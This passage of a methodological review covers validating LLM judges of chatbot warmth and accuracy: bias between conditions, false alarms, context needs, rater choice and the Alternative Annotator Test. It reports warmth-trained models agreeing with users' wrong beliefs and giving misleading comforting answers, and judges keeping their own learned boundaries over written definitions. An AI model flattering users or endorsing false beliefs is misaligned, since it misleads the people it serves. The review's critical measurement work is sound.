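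Changing the prompt changed the scores even when the judge stayed the same. Llama's rubric prompt raised the score by 24 points for ordinary answers and by 20 for TRACE-LD answers. Sun's text puts the prompt's effect at 7 points, which doesn't match the paper's table. Whichever figure is right, anyone comparing the 60% from one prompt with the 83% from another would be measuring the prompt's effect.

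### Reports that a judge counted as assertions

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* describes a judge that attributed errors to AI agents that had only reported them. The study used teams of three agents that planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each agent saw everything the others wrote.

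GPT-4o mini checked each output against six facts. It flagged 28.9% of the facts when the agents worked separately and 55.4% when they shared messages. The author took this to mean that sharing messages had spread errors through the team. An earlier version of the paper had drawn the same conclusion from other runs.

But an agent that wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" was flagged for mentioning Lisbon. The author therefore had three newer judges relabel the saved outputs and separate errors the agent asserted from errors it attributed to another source. Asserted errors fell from 12.5% to 10.4%, which could be chance, while attributed errors rose from 14.8% to 36.9%. Of 50 outputs from teammates who had seen the wrong city, the judges labelled 49 as attributing the error to another source and none as asserting it.

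If the judge was meant to detect falsehoods that an agent asserts, it was wrong each time it flagged an accurate report of a teammate's error. Agents had far more of their teammates' errors to report when they saw each other's messages, so the judge's specificity fell in the condition that the study was testing.

The wrong city affected two of the six facts, the destination and the airport, and the booking agent's two teammates wrote five-eighths of the outputs. If the teammates reported the wrong city and airport in all of those outputs without believing them, the resulting bias could raise the score by as much as 2/6 × 5/8, or 20.8 points. It actually raised the score by 20.4 points.

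The author has withdrawn the claim that sharing messages spread the error. The new labels also come from LLM judges, human labels for 120 outputs are still pending, and the condition with shared messages had only 10 trials. In a later set of 40 trials per condition, asserted errors were 5.1 points lower with shared messages when two judges had to agree, and 1.6 points higher when one was enough. A small effect in either direction is still possible, but not one close to the original 26.5 points.

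### Rare failures and false alarms

When failures are rare, a judge can be right most of the time and still be wrong almost every time it raises a flag. This happened at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe 21 judges there, each looking for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, and only 24 (0.6%) were right.

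The judges had returned 21 × 2,482, or 52,122, verdicts in all, so they had wrongly flagged about 7.6% of the acceptable results. The share of flags that are right is

correct flags = q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

where q is the share of outputs with a failure, a is the share of failures that the judge flags, and b is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. If one output in a thousand has a failure and b is 7.6%, a judge that catches every failure will still be wrong about 99% of the time when it raises a flag. A comparison of two versions of a product based on such flags would mostly measure which version sets off more false alarms.

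Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes. They required up to five runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag, chose the judge model separately for each kind of failure, and rewrote the criteria so that only clear failures counted. The judges then raised 88 flags on the same cases, of which 43 (49%) were correct. The judges also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had created to check that they hadn't become too lenient.

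The improvement is large, but the exact figures are uncertain. The team measured the new settings on the same cases it had used to develop them, and it checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. The severe cases also don't show how many borderline failures the new judges miss, and the team deliberately wrote the new criteria to let many of those pass.

One of the old criteria would have caused differential error in a study of warmth. The sycophancy judge flagged any reply with three or more phrases of praise close together, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections, as in "Your paragraph correctly identifies both causes; let's sharpen the second". A warm tutor would get more of these flags than a brisk one, whether or not it flattered anyone. The effect was small at MagicSchool, where this judge flagged only 0.32% of the test cases.

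At the same company, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge partway through a comparison, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate to establish that the judge had caused the drop. The team might have mistaken a smaller drop, of perhaps three or four points, for a real decline.

### Training models to be warm

Differential error is a particular concern in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues because it used an LLM judge to compare the accuracy of warm and ordinary replies. Its finding that warmth training increased errors could be wrong if the judge was more likely to misgrade one style than the other.

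The researchers started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared publicly, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy, and the researchers compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. The models' warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each model after two passes with its original version.

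In outline, their GPT-2 warmth metric gives a text x the score

W(x) = log P(x | warm opening) − log P(x | cold opening)

where P is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the text. A reply that is ten times as probable after "My friend said" as after "The stranger said" scores log 10, or about 2.3. A reply that is equally probable after both scores 0. The researchers applied the metric to replies to 1,500 prompts that they had kept out of the training data.

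All the warm openings begin with "My" and all the cold ones with "The", so the metric may partly capture a personal or informal style that readers don't experience as warmth. But people did rate the trained models' replies as warmer. Errors in the metric also can't directly affect the accuracy results, because the study used the metric to check that the training had worked.

The researchers tested accuracy with 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions), and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o graded the replies. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a statistical model that accounted for differences between the tasks and the language models.

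The rise in errors varied widely between models. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives separate results for each model, and the table shows the rise in percentage points.

| Model | Question with no additions | User says they are sad | Sad user also states a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|
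| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |

For questions with no additions, the gap between the warm and original versions of the models has a simple average of 6.8 points, so the abstract's range of 10 to 30 points describes the larger effects rather than the typical one. Adding sadness widened the gap for three models and narrowed it for the other two. The published paper reports that sadness widened the average gap to 11.9 points.

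### Could the judge have produced the result?

GPT-4o received each question and reply along with a correct and an incorrect answer, so it mostly had to match the reply to one of the two answers. To check its grades, two of the researchers graded a sample of 470 replies, 235 from the accuracy tests and 235 from a separate test of whether the models refused harmful requests. On the accuracy replies, GPT-4o agreed with one researcher 90.2% of the time (kappa 0.81) and with the other 86.0% of the time (kappa 0.73). The two researchers agreed with each other 95.7% of the time (kappa 0.92).

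The agreement is good, but Ibrahim and colleagues report it for warm and original models together. Readers would need separate figures to see whether the judge's errors differ between the two, and even those figures would be imprecise with 235 replies.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the study. Suppose the sample contained about 118 replies from warm models and 118 from original ones, and GPT-4o misgraded 5% of each group. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two error rates would be

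1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 118) ≈ 0.056

or ±5.6 points. If GPT-4o misgraded 10% of the replies, which is closer to its actual disagreement with the researchers, the margin would be ±7.7 points. The human check alone therefore can't rule out a differential error as large as the reported effect.

The grading instructions make such an error less likely because they required GPT-4o to mark a reply correct if any part matched the correct answer, and incorrect only if the reply supported the wrong answer or contradicted the right one. GPT-4o would have had to reject about one in twelve of the warm models' correct answers, and none of the originals', for such rejections to create a 6.8-point gap between equally accurate models.

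These lenient rules probably led the judge to miss some of the warm models' errors. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, a warm model is asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack and replies that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". A reader could easily take that as a yes, but a judge looking for an explicit false answer might not count it as an error.

The rule about matching any part could also have favoured the original models, because their replies were longer (877 characters on average, compared with 734 for the warm models) and a longer reply has more chances to include the right answer. When the researchers accounted for length, the estimated rise in errors fell only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

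The control that the researchers emphasise most was to train three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', depending on the model and the test condition. Fine-tuning on these conversations was therefore not enough to make a model less accurate. But this control can't rule out a biased judge, because a judge that was biased only against warm wording would have produced the same pattern.

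A test with system prompts is more informative about the judge. The researchers told the original models to be warm instead of training them to be. On unmodified questions, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 82.5%, while Qwen's fell from 82.6% to 78.5%. If GPT-4o had simply marked down warm wording, Llama's score should have fallen too. This is evidence against a general bias but doesn't rule one out, because the prompt may have made the models less warm than the training did.

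The sycophancy results support the same conclusion. The gap between warm and original models grew from 6.8 points on unmodified questions to 12.1 points when users expressed both an emotion and a wrong belief. If the judge penalised warm wording by a constant amount, the penalty would affect both gaps equally, so it would not explain the increase.

The effect mostly disappeared when no LLM judge was involved. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems, a simple program checked the answers, and the warm models did about as well as the originals. The one exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. These results show that most of the models kept their knowledge, but they can't confirm or refute a decline in open conversation, because warmth has little room to matter in a test question, where nobody needs comfort or agreement.

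Refusals may have distorted the comparison slightly. The researchers left refusals out of every test except the one on disinformation, where they counted a refusal as correct. On MedQA, the original Llama 3.1 70B refused 633 of 14,000 times and its warm version refused 50 times. If the original model refused mainly on hard questions, leaving those out lowered its error rate, while the warm version answered them and got some wrong. Even if all the extra answers were wrong, they would add at most about 4 percentage points to the warm version's error rate on MedQA. Some other models refused more often after warmth training, so refusals can't explain the overall result.

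GPT-4o also rewrote the study's training data, was one of the models under test, and graded the answers. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to favour text from their own model family. The warm models were trained on GPT-4o's rewrites, so such a preference would more likely have helped than hurt them.

These checks make it likely that warmth training did reduce accuracy in most of these models, but the size of the reduction is less certain than it looks from the p-value below 0.001. That p-value comes from about 440,000 graded replies, and grading more replies doesn't remove a judge's bias. Separate human grades for warm and original replies would help, and researchers could use them to correct the estimate. At the 5% error rate from the illustration, narrowing the margin from ±5.6 points to ±2 would take about 900 human-graded replies from each group.

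## What context a judge needs and whose ratings count

Suppose a chatbot replies, "Hey, don't worry. You haven't done anything wrong, and you're going to be fine." An LLM judge that sees only this reply would probably rate it as warm. The right rating depends on who received the reply, as these three invented cases show.

| Recipient | Effect of the reply | What the judge needs to know |
|---|---|---|
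| A woman whose father died last week, and who blames herself for missing his last call | Comforts her | The earlier turns, where she mentioned the death and the call |
| A man who has stopped his insulin because he thinks a diet has cured his type 1 diabetes | Reassures him about a decision that could kill him | His situation and the medical facts |
| An elderly patient who writes in formal Korean to a hospital's assistant about a missed appointment, and gets this reply in casual Korean | Tells him the truth but sounds disrespectful | The assistant's role, his age, the norms of address and the original wording |

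The man with diabetes may well find the reply warm, although it is false. In the Korean case, even a judge that knows the patient's age could miss the problem if it reads an English translation, which would lose the verb endings that mark respect in Korean.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, whose October 2026 study compared judges with and without source documents, give a general condition for when a judge has enough context. Let w be the situation that a reply y has to fit, a(y, w) whether the reply is acceptable in that situation, and h(w) the part of the situation that the judge sees. For any two situations w and w′, the judge has enough context if

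h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every reply y.

A judge has enough context when any two situations that look the same to it call for the same verdict. A judge that sees only the reply has almost the same input in the first two cases, so it will give both the same rating, apart from random variation. A more capable model could guess at the missing facts but could not recover them. The evaluator can leave out anything that would not change a verdict, such as the name of the woman's father.

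### How much context to supply

A judge may need only a small part of the available material. When Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak gave a judge the most relevant 11% of a source document, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole document. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors the judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document did more harm, raising false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

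Giving the judge the source accounted for the entire gain in errors found, while stating the requirements did the most to reduce false alarms. Showing the judge the user's question improved neither. The study tested factual errors and instruction following, though, and this result probably doesn't apply to warmth, because the user's message is often the only evidence of how the user feels. Most of the numerical predictions the researchers derived from their theory failed, so the study's measurements are more useful than its theory.

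Missing context can also make answers worse when a system uses a judge's feedback to revise them. In one experiment, a chatbot's answers met 84% of the user's requirements. After the chatbot revised them using feedback from a judge that had seen neither the user's request nor the detailed requirements, they met 70%. When the researchers told the chatbot to revise without any feedback, they met 87%. Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but the drop was nearly as large when the judge saw the request without the detailed requirements. Revising replies with feedback from a warmth judge that lacks context could cause the same problem, for example by adding reassurance to the reply about insulin.

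### The user's situation

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a judge's rating of the same advice changes when the judge is given a description of the recipient. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and personal finance. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each profile.

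The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For users of medium vulnerability, scores were about a point lower than for the generic user on health questions and almost the same on finance questions. For users of low vulnerability, scores were the same as for the generic user or slightly higher.

In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question so that the chatbot could adapt its advice. They tried the facts users said they were most likely to disclose and the facts professionals considered most relevant. Neither set eliminated the difference between the two kinds of score, so an evaluator can't assume that a realistic question contains everything the judge needs.

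The direction of the main result is plausible, but its size is uncertain because nobody compared o3's scores with human ratings. A judge might mark down any advice to someone described as poor, ill and alone. Kempermann and colleagues treat the pattern's consistency across three chatbots and two subjects as some evidence of reliability, but o3 graded all of them, so a bias in o3 would produce the same pattern. Scoring advice that is harmless for everyone would help to separate a real risk from a general reaction to the profile.

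### Speech that a judge reads as text

A model judging a voice assistant also often reads a transcript instead of hearing what the user heard. In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) ran 38 scripted conversations with OpenAI's gpt-realtime, which produces speech directly. Over seven turns, a simulated user gradually revealed a mental health problem, then asked the assistant to be their therapist or to check in on them every day. GPT-4o rated the warmth of each reply from the text of that reply and the user's latest message, without the recording or the earlier turns.

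The judge's warmth ratings rose gradually over the conversation. But the spoken reply to the final request was 4.5 seconds shorter, slightly faster, lower in pitch and 1.5 decibels quieter than the first three replies. Kim and colleagues interpret these changes as a move away from warmth.

That interpretation may be wrong, since a low, quiet voice can also sound tender. Two people listened to 30 clips and rated their warmth, but their ratings agreed poorly (an intraclass correlation of 0.13). Their ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with the judge's, so the transcript seems to have captured part of what they heard. That correlation may be inflated, because the researchers chose clips from the conversations the judge had rated warmest and coldest. The study shows that the voice changed in ways the judge could not detect, but not that users would have found it colder.

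### When more than one rating is reasonable

Even with full context, a reply can support more than one rating. A brisk "You've got this. Ring the clinic at nine" could reasonably count as warm or as cold. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when evaluators ignore this. Most human ratings come from *forced choice*, in which a rater must pick one answer. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable.

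*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes how opinions turn into forced choices. For a single item,

O = F E θ\*

Here θ\* contains the shares of raters who would accept each possible set of answers after careful thought. E accounts for lapses of attention, and F accounts for which answer people pick when several seem reasonable. O contains the shares of raters who choose each answer.

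Suppose 20% of people would accept only "warm" as a label for the brisk reply, 20% only "cold", and 60% either. If those who accept either pick "cold" four times out of five, and nobody makes a mistake, then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32% of people choose "warm". Now suppose a judge accepts the labels in the same proportions, but picks "warm" four times out of five when either would do. It chooses "warm" 68% of the time. The majority verdicts are opposite only because the judge and the people choose differently when both labels are acceptable.

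Forcing raters to choose between two labels can lead an evaluator to select the wrong judge. Suppose that, of 100 replies, 30 are clearly warm, 30 are clearly cold and 40 could be either, and that people who have to choose call all 40 "cold". Judge A is right on every clear reply but calls the 40 "warm", so it agrees with people on 60% of the replies. Judge B gets 12 clear replies wrong but calls the 40 "cold", so it agrees on 88%. An evaluator who compares these rates would pick B, although all of A's verdicts were reasonable and 12 of B's were not.

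The choice of method also affects how many of the chatbot's replies an evaluator reports as warm. The share is 30% under forced choice, but 70% if a reply counts as warm whenever "warm" is a reasonable label. Both figures are correct because they measure different things.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. When they selected a judge using forced-choice ratings, where raters must pick one answer, it performed up to 31% worse than a judge selected using response sets, where raters mark every answer they find reasonable. The typical loss may be much smaller. They treat the full response set as the thing to measure, so the result matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know which answer people would pick. For forms with only "yes" and "no", they describe a simple alternative, which is to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it when both answers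 are reasonable.

### Why uncertain ratings can make a judge look good

Evaluators often consider a judge good enough if it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, showed that this test becomes too easy to pass when people are uncertain. If two people label 100 contentious replies "warm" or "cold" and agree on only 40, a coin toss will match each person on about 50, and so seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other.

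The same thing happened with a real judge. Claude 3 Sonnet and five people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The table shows agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Items | Share of items | People with one another | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
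| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems slightly better than a person. Its agreement with people was lowest on the uncertain items, at 0.37, but agreement between people fell even further on those items, so the judge did better by comparison. On the items where people were unanimous, the judge still differed from them fairly often.

The table is also somewhat unfair to the judge. People agree perfectly in the second row because Elangovan and colleagues selected those items for unanimity. A fairer test would compare the judge with another person whose labels played no part in the selection. Still, the warning applies strongly to warmth. People's ratings of a single reply often vary widely, so a judge that matches the level of human agreement may have met a very low standard.

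### Choosing the raters

Before comparing a judge with people, an evaluator has to decide which people to use, and the right choice depends on the construct being measured. Chehbouni and colleagues cite interviews in which academic and industry practitioners were often unclear about what expertise human raters needed.

Recipients know best whether a reply felt warm, because the impression is theirs. They are poor judges of whether the reply was true or good for them, as the example of the man with diabetes shows. They may also rate generously, as recipients in the empathy study tended to.

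*Onlookers* can compare many replies but have to imagine how the recipient felt. Crowdworkers, who are usually onlookers, can represent ordinary readers if the evaluator recruits suitable people, but they may miss bad advice. *Subject experts* can recognise bad advice and judge skill, though their training may make them react differently from the people a chatbot serves.

Sometimes the most important raters belong to an *affected group*, such as people with a disability that a reply describes. A majority vote can hide their view. If one rater in ten belongs to the group, and all of its members find a reply insulting while nobody else does, the majority label will be "not insulting", with 90% agreement. Reporting the group's ratings separately would reveal the disagreement.

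### Dietitians, psychologists and laypeople

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of expert and lay ratings in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 25 questions in their own field. Ten laypeople per field then compared the same answers. GPT-4 also judged them, either with an ordinary prompt or with instructions to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with each group about which answer was better overall.

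| Human raters | Field | Ordinary prompt | Expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Dietetics | 64% | 68% |
| Experts | Mental health | 60% | 64% |
| Laypeople | Dietetics | 80% | 76% |
| Laypeople | Mental health | 80% | 76% |

Experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. Their explanations suggest why GPT-4 differed from them. It tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a patient. It also missed some harmful advice. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms.

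GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may know much more about clinical practice. But newer evidence suggests that agreement with experts is an unstable standard, because experts can disagree widely with one another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight qualities. They had trained with a shared rubric and used it for their ratings, yet their intraclass correlations were only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a judge's mistakes could matter most, and least about ADHD.

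Replies of similar quality could account for part of this, but the psychiatrists' explanations suggest that they really disagreed. Each had a coherent clinical approach, and they differed on how much risk to tolerate and how directive a chatbot should be. Averaging their scores could produce a standard that none of them would accept. The study did not test an LLM judge, but it shows that a judge's agreement with one psychiatrist would be a poor guide to its agreement with another.

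### Does giving the judge a rater's profile help?

An evaluator who has chosen a reference group might tell the judge to act as a member of that group. Szymanski and colleagues' expert persona raised GPT-4's agreement with experts by 4 percentage points and lowered its agreement with laypeople by the same amount. An effective persona would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 4, as it would be if each summarised 25 questions. In that case, the persona changed agreement by a net of one question in each comparison.

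Results on narrower questions were mixed. In mental health, the persona raised agreement about professional standards from 64% to 73% but lowered agreement about clarity from 70% to 40%. Each figure is based on only about ten questions. Agreement about clarity may have fallen because the persona made GPT-4 favour technical language, which the psychologists didn't want.

A recipient's profile can give the judge a fact that changes the correct verdict, such as "This user stopped taking insulin on Monday", whereas a rater's profile, such as "Act as a psychologist", assigns a role and relies on what the model already associates with it. The evidence for supplying facts is much better, although judges don't always use them well. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which common safety judges received a user's profile and still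 missed many of the dangers to that user.

### Language and culture

Explaining a term helps a judge that doesn't already know it. Alloula and colleagues tested this with 13 judges and wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, which most of the judges were unlikely to know. A short explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%, and explanations of unrelated terms did little harm. In French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already understood them.

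A judge's weakness in a whole language is harder to fix. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots to write articles based on false claims in eight languages. Native speakers labelled each response as complying or refusing, and the researchers compared three judges with those labels. Agreement usually exceeded 85%, but in Igbo, a Nigerian language, it was notably lower and varied more between judges.

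Recognising refusals was an easy task. Two people agreed on 97% of a first sample of 100 responses, since it is usually obvious whether a chatbot has written an article. Warmth depends on subtler signals, such as forms of address, so a judge that does poorly at recognising refusals in Igbo is unlikely to be reliable on warmth. The truthfulness judges that Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested also did worst in Basque, another language with relatively little text online.

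When a judge is more accurate in some languages than in others, its errors can distort comparisons between languages. Khan and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to judge about 670,000 further responses, so part of any difference between Igbo and English in those results could come from the judge. Comparisons between countries within one language are safer, because the judge reads the same language throughout.

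Cultural norms can differ between places that share a language. A bank that uses a customer's first name and makes a joke may seem friendly in one country and careless in another. A judge needs to know which culture the text is meant for, and native speakers from that culture need to check its ratings, because fluent speakers who grew up elsewhere may miss the same things the judge does.

### The case for one explicit standard

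Because people disagree so much, some evaluators prefer to write down one standard and have the judge apply it to everyone. People can read and criticise a published standard, and scores from different months remain comparable if the standard and the judge stay the same. A written standard can also protect users from popular but bad answers. For example, it can forbid flattery, which a judge trained to match people's ratings will reward if most people enjoy it.

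This approach suits truthfulness, because a false claim about insulin is false whatever readers think of it. It also suits duties a developer chooses to impose, such as giving a suicidal user a crisis line number. When warmth means the impression a reply makes on readers, a standard can specify whose impression counts and in what setting, but it can't determine what those readers will feel.

Raters can also apply the same written standard differently. The three psychiatrists shared a rubric and still disagreed. LLM judges may apply a standard of their own instead of the written one. Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe" in the prompt, for example by declaring a normally forbidden subject acceptable, and measured how often each judge's verdicts changed. The judges mostly kept to the boundaries they had learned in training. The researchers also cite an earlier study of four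 judges in which some adapted when the definition became more lenient, so the problem may depend on the model and on how far the new definition departs from the usual one.

An evaluator who prefers one standard can test whether the judge applies it by writing two versions that require opposite verdicts on some replies. For the hospital's assistant, one version could treat casual speech as friendly and the other as disrespectful. If the judge rates the casual replies the same under both, its scores come from its own idea of warmth rather than from the prompt.

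## How to validate a judge with human ratings

After choosing the raters, an evaluator must decide which texts to have them rate, how closely the judge must match their ratings, and what to do about the judge's errors. Published studies often handle these steps poorly, even in leading journals.

### Current practice

*Validating LLMs in social science*, a July 2026 review, screened 2,143 papers that eight leading journals published between 2022 and late 2025. Twenty-seven of the papers prompted a language model to measure a social concept. They contained 50 measurement tasks, nearly all involving labelling texts. Researchers reported no validation for 8 tasks. For 39 (38 in the review's chart), they tested convergent validity by comparing the model's output with labels they treated as correct. Other kinds of validity were rare, and 28 of the 42 validated tasks had evidence of only one kind.

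The comparisons were often weak, though most studies used several raters. For 29 tasks, researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. They usually reported raw agreement or a correlation, and for 6 tasks they didn't report how well the human raters agreed with one another. One study checked 50 of 68,000 posts.

Validation has similar gaps in other fields. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that the median number of experts who checked the judge was three across 49 studies, 13 of which had none. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that 15 of 33 papers relied on judges from a single model family. It also describes the use of judges in French, German, Italian and Chinese without any comparison with human ratings.

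The weakest form of validation is a single agreement figure based on one person's labels for a few dozen items. If a judge agrees with that person on 45 of 50 answers, the agreement rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%. If five of those answers are false and the judge catches three, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false answers it catches is 23% to 88%.

With only one rater, nobody can tell whether a disagreement is the judge's error, the rater's error or a reasonable difference. A second rater helps, as *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) shows. An expert labelled 320 chatbot responses to users who disagreed with the chatbot, and the judge's kappa with that expert was only 0.52. A second expert labelled 100 of the same responses without seeing the other labels, and the two experts' kappa was 0.54, so the categories may have been hard for anyone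 to apply.

A high agreement figure can also hide a judge's failure at its main task. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), language models looked for faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs. About 5.5% of the pairs were problem cases. The models agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of pairs but found only 9–20% of the problem cases. Approving every pair would have produced about the same agreement. A single person agreed with the majority on 87% of pairs but found 47% of the problem cases, though most of their flags were false alarms.

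### The Alternative Annotator Test

Agreement statistics don't come with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one: a judge can replace a person if it matches the rest of the group about as well as that person does. The test needs at least three people, and they recommend 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one person.
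2. For each item, measure how well the judge matches the remaining people, and how well the omitted person matches them. For labels, the measure is the share of remaining people who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, it is the typical distance from their ratings.
3. Calculate ρ_judge, the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the omitted person does, and ρ_person, the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both.
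4. Test whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_person − ε. The allowance ε gives the judge credit for being cheaper than a person.
5. Repeat for every person, and correct the results for the number of tests. The *winning rate* is the share of people against whom the judge succeeds. A judge passes with a winning rate of at least 0.5.

The significance test in step 4 uses the average gap d = ρ_person − ρ_judge:

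t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item gaps. A sufficiently negative t means that the judge succeeds against that person.

Suppose Ana, two other people and a judge label 100 replies as warm or cold. The evaluator leaves out Ana and checks whether she or the judge better matches the other two. The judge does on 12 replies, Ana does on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so ρ_judge is 0.82, ρ_person is 0.88 and the gap is 0.06. The judge succeeds with an allowance of 0.2 (t ≈ −2.6, p ≈ 0.006) but fails with an allowance of 0.1 (t ≈ −0.7).

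Calderon and colleagues used an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The allowance is largest for experts because replacing them saves more money. But this makes the test most lenient on experts' tasks, and people often hire experts because mistakes on those tasks are serious.

They tried the test with six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With ordinary prompts, at least five of the six passed on each of three datasets about climate news and restaurant reviews. None passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval's ratings of summaries. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped two judges pass on SummEval.

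The LGBTeen dataset contains experts' assessments of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed overall. When Calderon and colleagues analysed the ten questions separately, every model passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five other questions, and none passed on the remaining four. The models often failed on questions that require emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A warmth judge that passes overall may therefore still fail on the specific question it is needed for.

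### What a pass does not prove

In the example with Ana, the judge did slightly worse than she did but passed because of the allowance. A pass means that, on texts like those in the sample, the judge is unlikely to be much worse than a typical rater from that group at matching the group's ratings.

A judge can pass the test without catching any falsehoods if falsehoods are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are false, three people identify all five, and a judge labels every answer "truthful". The judge falls short of each person on only five answers, a gap of 0.05. Even with the smallest allowance, 0.1, the judge succeeds against all three people (p ≈ 0.012) and passes. Anyone evaluating truthfulness would need the modification for unbalanced labels that Calderon and colleagues describe.

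The test also can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the human raters. For labels, the best possible judge provably always predicts the majority's choice, so a judge can pass while ignoring a minority that has good reason to disagree. Passing also doesn't rule out differential error.

### When different people rate different texts

The Alternative Annotator Test works best when the same few people rate everything, but in many projects each person rates only a handful of texts. Comparing the judge with one such person on 25 texts gives only a rough estimate of how often they agree. If they agree on 20, the 95% interval runs from 61% to 91%. More ratings can be hard to get in some fields. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at IBM, where few experts can still assess code in old languages such as COBOL. It warns that a team without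 enough human labels may end up using one unchecked model to approve another.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to this situation by pooling everyone's ratings. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of texts, picks three human ratings for each, and computes Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three ratings with the judge's and computes alpha again. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 with three human ratings, it must stay above 0.56 with the judge's rating included.

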